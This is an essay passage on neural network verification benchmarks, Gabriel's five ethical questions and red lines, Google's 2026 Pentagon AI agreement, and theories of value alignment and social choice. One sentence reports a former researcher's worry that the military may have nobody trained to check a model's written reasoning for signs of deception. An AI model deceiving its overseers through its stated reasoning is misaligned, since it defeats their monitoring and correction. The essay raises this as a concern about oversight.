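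Differential privacy, another item on the list, is a property of the training procedure. It limits how much adding or removing one person's record can change the probability of any outcome. With a privacy parameter of 0.1, that probability can rise by a factor of at most $e^{0.1}$, or about 10.5%. Engineers usually guarantee this limit by adding calibrated noise during training. The proof is based on the noise, so it doesn't require analysing the finished network.

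Proving that a network is uncertain about unfamiliar inputs is harder. Qin wants a medical network to show uncertainty when an input is unlike its training data. Requiring low confidence is easy to write down, but a proof also needs a definition of the unfamiliar inputs. Qin and colleagues had trouble defining ordinary inputs too. They could not define a "reasonable" picture of a digit, so they settled for small regions around test examples.

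### How large a network can be verified

Researchers compare verification tools at the annual International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, VNN-COMP. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams took part in 2025. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) ranks thirteen tools for July 2026. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound. In the main track it settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems, 1,982 with proofs and 1,182 with counterexamples.

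Verification has improved much since 2019. One set of 186 problems concerns 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to avoid collisions. The original checks took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all the problems, taking no more than about two minutes on each. α,β-CROWN also proved all 18 properties of a much larger network, an ImageNet classifier with 138 million parameters.

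Parameter counts are a poor guide to difficulty, though. Some of those 18 properties let only a single pixel change. On two tiny vision transformers, with at most 76,000 parameters, α,β-CROWN proved 123 of 200 properties at 1/255, each within 100 seconds. The α,β-CROWN team had proposed this set of problems and removed the easiest cases. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200, but that result should be treated with caution. ACT gave ten wrong answers elsewhere in the competition, and this test set can hardly expose a false proof because it leaves out most cases with known counterexamples.

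The hardest image problems come from certified training, which uses bounds to make a network easier to verify. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the best such model in Ladner and colleagues' report has a proven accuracy of 35.49% and an ordinary accuracy of 57.19%. The leading adversarially trained model has an accuracy of 73.71% under attack, but this is not proven. For some certified models, α,β-CROWN left up to 14.33% of pictures undecided, even with 1,000 seconds per picture.

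Language models are further from strict proof. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies bounds to next-token prediction in the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2. At one radius, the method certified 54% of 50 samples with a safety factor of 1.5, and 40% with a factor of 2. The larger factor removed every false certificate found in testing. But a factor chosen because tests found no errors can still fail on untested inputs, so these certificates are not proofs in the sense used here.

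Verification tools can have bugs. α,β-CROWN gave one wrong answer in the main track. Many tools also assume exact arithmetic, while real networks round their numbers, so the result in a borderline case can differ when the network runs. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require proofs that other software can check.

Ladner and colleagues call the verification of traditionally designed systems successful, but describe the verification of neural networks as still an open problem. This is partly because programmers divide code into parts with known purposes, and a proof can follow those divisions, while a trained network's parameters come with no such plan. The requirements for ordinary software are also clearer, since "never crashes with a memory error" can be specified without defining a visual category such as "cat".

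AI is speeding up work on network verification. The competition's runner-up, Vibecheck, was built in two months using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and gave no wrong answers in the main track. Better tools will let researchers verify larger networks, but researchers will still need a specification to check them against.

### Requirements that resist formal statement

The main objection to Qin's programme is that the most important requirements may have no adequate formal statement. Fairness has several formal definitions, and somebody has to choose between them, as the dispute over COMPAS showed. Even if a verifier proved that changing a person's recorded race never changes a model's decision, the model could still discriminate through proxies for race.

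Harmlessness is harder to specify. The safeNLP problems at VNN-COMP are one attempt. They use two datasets, one of users asking whether they are talking to a machine and one of medical questions to which a chatbot might give harmful advice. Researchers rewrote each relevant sentence in several ways, turned each version into a list of 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box that contained them. The specification is that a small classifier must recognise everything in the box. α,β-CROWN proved this for 418 of 1,080 boxes and found counterexamples in the other 662. The proofs are sound, but the box only approximates the meaning that the researchers care about. A new paraphrase may fall outside the box, where the proof does not apply, and a counterexample inside it may not correspond to any sentence that a person could write.

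Qin recommends continually revising flawed metrics, and she applies the same approach to deployment. She says developers should first test the requirements they already know, then deploy on a small scale, turn the problems they discover into new specifications, and expand gradually. She says nobody can know before deployment whether testing has been sufficient. Her approach is a good answer to the objection that a specification is incomplete, because an incomplete specification can still rule out real failures. Each revision requires a new proof, since the old proof covers only the old specification.

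Her answer works less well when failures are rare or hard to see. If a system causes serious harm once in 100,000 uses, a trial of 10,000 uses has only about a 10% chance of revealing it. An unfair pattern may stay hidden even when it is common, because it is visible only when someone collects results by group. Revision also cannot settle a disagreement over which values a specification should express, because people who disagree about values may still agree on all the test results.

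## The five ethical questions and the limits that must not be crossed

Gabriel's half of the lecture covers how to decide which projects are acceptable and which values they should serve. Researchers in 2020 already had plenty of guidance on values. In their slides, Qin and Gabriel name the European Union's guidelines for trustworthy AI, the principles of the OECD (an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies), the Beijing AI Principles, and the Asilomar AI Principles, which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published in 2017. They then list fairness, privacy and transparency, individual rights, and shared benefit from science among the key values.

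Gabriel wants to close the gap between such principles and practice. For example, one Asilomar principle is that AI should benefit and empower as many people as possible. Few would object to this, but it gives little guidance to an engineer deciding whether to build a face recogniser for an airport. This criticism is slightly unfair to the EU, whose guidelines include a long checklist for developers, but most of that checklist concerns how to build a system well. Gabriel's process can also end with a decision not to build it.

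### The process

Gabriel's five questions come in a fixed order:

1. Does the technology have socially beneficial uses? The slides suggest looking at well-being, autonomy, justice, public institutions and global challenges.
2. Might it cause harm, directly or indirectly? It could damage health, well-being or dignity, restrict freedom, lead to unfair treatment, weaken public institutions or civic culture, or infringe human rights.
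3. Can anyone reduce or eliminate these risks? Developers can control the release of a technology or of information about it, add technical safeguards, help the public understand it, or seek new policies and laws.
4. With these measures in place, does the project cross a red line, a moral limit that holds whatever the benefits? The slides list consent, weapons, surveillance, and international law and human rights.
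5. If it crosses none, are the benefits greater than the risks that remain?

Gabriel adds two final tests: whether you have thought about everyone the decision could affect, and whether you might later have reason to regret it.

The questions about benefit and harm cover almost the same values. Asking both matters because the people who benefit are often not the people who are harmed. A face recogniser may help the police find a missing child and also help them identify protesters. The slides offer no considerations for weighing benefits against harms, so a reviewer has to decide how much loss of privacy is justified by the number of children found. Asking who could be affected at least makes it harder to overlook the protesters.

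The red lines come before the weighing of benefits and harms because if enough benefit could override a limit, crossing it would be just another harm to weigh. Suppose a team wants to train a diagnostic model on a million patients' records without asking them, and expects it to save 500 lives a year. A red line requiring consent would stop the team whatever its estimate. Without one, a high enough estimate would justify going ahead, and an optimistic team can always raise its estimate. The question about red lines comes after the one about mitigation because the team can still go back and ask the patients.

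Philosophers call such a limit a side constraint. The usual objection is that respecting one seems perverse when crossing it would prevent more harm. For example, a more accurate weapon might kill fewer bystanders. One answer is that the people estimating the benefits usually want the project to go ahead, and a limit fixed in advance guards against their bias. This works only if the limit is precise. The word "weapons" doesn't settle whether a researcher may work on missile defence or software that schedules an army's fuel deliveries.

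### Google's list of 2018

Google, DeepMind's parent company, had already tried to write more precise limits after its staff revolted over Project Maven, a Pentagon project that used AI to analyse drone footage. About 4,000 employees signed a petition against the project, according to International Business Times UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*, and Google abandoned the work.

Google's *AI Principles* then named four kinds of application that the company would not design or deploy. Three closely match the lecture's red lines: weapons and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or directly help to do so, surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms, and technologies whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. The fourth, technology likely to cause overall harm, has an exception when the benefits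 substantially outweigh the risks. Google's list of prohibitions therefore includes a weighing test, which Gabriel keeps separate from the red lines.

The lecture added consent. Google mentioned consent only in a privacy promise to give people an "opportunity for notice and consent", not in its list of applications to refuse.

The "principal purpose" wording left a gap that later became important. A general-purpose language model isn't made to injure anyone, even if an army uses it to choose targets. The word "implementation" might cover that use, but Google would have to know about it. Google also said the list might change.

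### The Pentagon agreement

On 4 February 2025, Google removed the bans on weapons and surveillance. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, and James Manyika, a Google senior vice president, explained why in Google's *Responsible AI*. They wrote that AI had become a general-purpose technology, that there was global competition to lead in it, and that democracies should lead, "guided by core values like freedom, equality, and respect for human rights". They wanted companies and governments that share these values to build AI that, among other things, supports national security. They said Google would still follow widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, and would always assess whether the benefits of specific work substantially outweighed the risks. In Gabriel's terms, Google moved weapons and surveillance from the question about red lines to the weighing of benefits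 against risks.

In *Google Announces Willingness to Develop AI for Weapons*, Human Rights Watch called the change proof that voluntary guidelines cannot replace enforceable law. The group did not know how closely Google had followed the old list, but noted that employees could at least cite it.

In 2026 the Pentagon pressed AI companies to allow "all lawful use" of their models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the government labelled it a supply chain risk. Google agreed on 27 April, according to a person familiar with the deal cited in Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). Google confirmed to Bloomberg that it had amended its Pentagon contract. Also on 27 April, more than 600 employees publicly urged Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse, according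 to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including Google. Its *Classified Networks AI Agreements* describes the permitted use as "lawful operational use".

The more detailed contract terms come from the news site The Information, whose report Reuters could not verify. According to the Reuters account in The Jerusalem Post, the contract allows "any lawful government purpose" and requires Google to help adjust its safety settings and filters at the government's request. The parties agree that the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons, including target selection, without appropriate human oversight and control. Google has no right to veto the government's lawful operational decisions. The full text was not public in September 2026, when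 Biddle (2026) reported in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* that The Intercept was waiting for the government to hand over Google's classified contract.

### The agreement under the five questions

On benefits, the War Department expects the models to help personnel combine data, understand a situation and make decisions. Alex Turner, a research scientist who left Google DeepMind on 9 June 2026 over the agreement, proposed limits that would still have allowed some military uses, such as missile defence. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who joined in 2023 to work on routing power through electrical grids and resigned in October, had broader objections. She wrote in her resignation letter, quoted in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026), that she no longer believed the technology would have "a net positive impact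 on society". She also objected to Google's work for Israel's military, so her disagreement with Google extends from the first question to the last.

The parties disagree more sharply about mitigation. A Google spokesperson told Reuters that giving the government access to commercial models under industry-standard terms was a responsible approach, according to The Star's *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026). Turner (2026), in *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, replies that the words "should not" are not binding. He also guesses that the models will run on secure military servers that Google cannot see into, which is plausible because classified networks are normally cut off from commercial ones. He worries that the military may have nobody trained to check a model's written reasoning for signs of deception.

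Google and its critics describe the red lines in almost the same words. Google says it opposes AI for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance without appropriate human oversight. Critics answer that this commitment rests on contract language that isn't legally binding, as Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reported. They disagree about whether a company has kept to a red line if it states the limit but gives up the means of enforcing it. The slides do not address this question. Turner argues that such a company has not kept to the red line, because a company that chooses not to know how its product is used is still responsible for that use.

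Google has acted at least once on its promise to keep weighing benefits against risks. In February 2026 it left a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop drone swarms after an internal ethics review, according to The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal*. Turner welcomes this as a sign that Google's review can stop a project. But the reviewers knew what the drones were for. Turner argues that nobody can weigh the benefits and harms of "any lawful use" when the uses are unknown and the user will not disclose them. This seems to be his strongest objection, because it holds even if one accepts Google's case for helping democracies.

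Google's *Progress Report* (2026) describes expert reviews before each AI launch and monitoring for misuse of its consumer products afterwards. Before launch, reviewers can assess what a model can do, but not a mission that an officer plans months later.

The two sides disagree partly because they are judging different things. Gabriel's opening questions are about a "technology", while his question about red lines is about a "proposed action". Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, easily passes when judged as a technology because it has beneficial uses. Letting a military use it for any lawful purpose is a much riskier action. Reviewers can reach opposite conclusions if they don't specify whether they are judging the technology or the action.

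The final tests also reveal a gap in the reported terms, which restrict only *domestic* mass surveillance. That clause does not protect people outside the United States. Turner had earlier helped write a staff petition that sought protection only for Americans, and he says he regrets it.

### Who decides

Gabriel's process leaves open who answers the questions, and what happens if a company dislikes the answer. DeepMind had made firmer promises than those on Google's list. According to Turner (2026), in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, Hassabis has said that the terms of DeepMind's 2014 sale to Google ruled out military and intelligence use. In 2018, DeepMind and several of its leaders also pledged not to support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Whether the new contract breaks that pledge is debatable, since permitting a use is not the same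 as building a weapon. But nobody outside the company had the power to enforce the pledge.

Turner's alternative was a 25-page proposal for a seven-person review body, appointed by Google's chief scientist and including two people from Google's cloud business. The body could delay a contract by up to ten days and could not block one, but management would have to tell AI staff each year about any times it had overruled the body. Turner says Hassabis sent the proposal to senior policy staff, who never gave him an assessment. This is only Turner's account, though he has published the proposal.

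Hassabis once sought a partly independent board for DeepMind, but Pichai refused. Hassabis later came to favour personal trust and a seat "at the table", and according to Turner, he doubted that a board would do the right thing in a crisis. Turner replies that an executive faces the same pressure with less transparency and a financial stake in the company. Trust in a person also lasts only as long as that person has the job. Fortune (2026) reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu took over the daily running of Google DeepMind from Hassabis in August 2026.

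Staff protest is a weaker check than it was at the time of Maven. Current and former employees told Fortune (2026) in May that they had lost much of their leverage over Google's policies. Turner now wants binding contracts, independent auditors and eventually legislation. The lecture lists "policy solutions and legal frameworks" among the ways to reduce risk, but a company can answer all five questions with neither in place.

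### Whose values

Even a binding review body would need values to apply, and its members might disagree about them as deeply as Turner and Google do. Gabriel addressed this problem in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), a paper on value alignment, or making AI systems act in accordance with human values. The lecture's slides have no section on value alignment, and the closest material is two spare slides on technology that can "lock in" value.

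Gabriel distinguishes the technical problem of encoding values in a system so that it reliably acts on them from the normative problem of deciding which values to encode. Qin's specifications help with the technical problem. Solving it completely would still leave the normative problem, because a system that perfectly follows bad principles is dangerous.

He also warns against postponing the choice of values until the engineering is finished, since a technique may suit some moral theories better than others. Reinforcement learning, for instance, trains a system to maximise a total reward, which fits theories that judge actions by the sum of their good and bad consequences. It fits red lines poorly because a large enough reward outweighs any finite penalty, so a red line has to limit which actions the system may choose.

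Gabriel compares several things a system might align with. A system that follows instructions literally may give people what they asked for rather than what they wanted, as happened to King Midas. One that follows a person's intentions will help with harmful plans. People's choices don't reliably show their preferences, because people act on false information or out of addiction, and even well-informed preferences can be cruel. Serving people's interests avoids some of these faults but leaves open what to do when interests conflict. He therefore favours principles that combine these considerations.

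People also disagree about moral principles, and Gabriel thinks AI developers should look for fair principles that people with different beliefs could endorse, rather than try to find the true ones and impose them. He considers three ways to do this. The first is to look for principles that different moral traditions already share, possibly human rights. The second is to use the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance" and ask what principles people would choose if they did not know their own position in society. The third is to combine people's actual views through voting or a similar procedure.

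Weidinger and colleagues, including Gabriel, tested the veil in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to Align AI Systems with Principles of Justice* (2023). Across five studies, 2,508 participants chose a principle for an AI assistant that would help a group whose members had unequal starting positions. Those who did not know their own position more often chose to help the worst-off member, and were more likely to keep their choice after learning how it affected them. These results are encouraging, but deciding how to share help in a game is far easier than deciding what an army may do with a language model.

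Gabriel and Geoff Keeling developed the argument in *A Matter of Principle?* (2025). They reject two common targets for alignment: following the user's intentions and being "helpful, honest and harmless". They argue that both give too little guidance when a system affects many parties, and that neither can be justified to everyone affected, including people who never use the system. They propose aligning AI with principles produced by fair processes, and these principles may differ between settings.

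In *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023), Abhilash Mishra raises a difficulty for any such process that relies on voting. Suppose three people rank three ways for an assistant to handle a risky request. The first person's order is refuse, warn, comply; the second's is warn, comply, refuse; and the third's is comply, refuse, warn. Two of the three prefer refusing to warning, two prefer warning to complying, and two prefer complying to refusing, so whichever option wins, a majority would rather have another. Mishra draws on general results of this kind to argue that no single voting rule can align a system with everyone's values democratically.

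Conitzer and colleagues are more hopeful. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), they argue that the study of voting rules can help developers combine conflicting judgements. The impossibility results show that no method can meet every desirable condition at once, but elections work without such a method. Gabriel and Keeling need a process that people can accept as fair, even if other processes would also be fair. Somebody must still pick the voting rule and decide who votes, and either choice can change the result. Mishra recommends requiring developers to disclose the rule they use.
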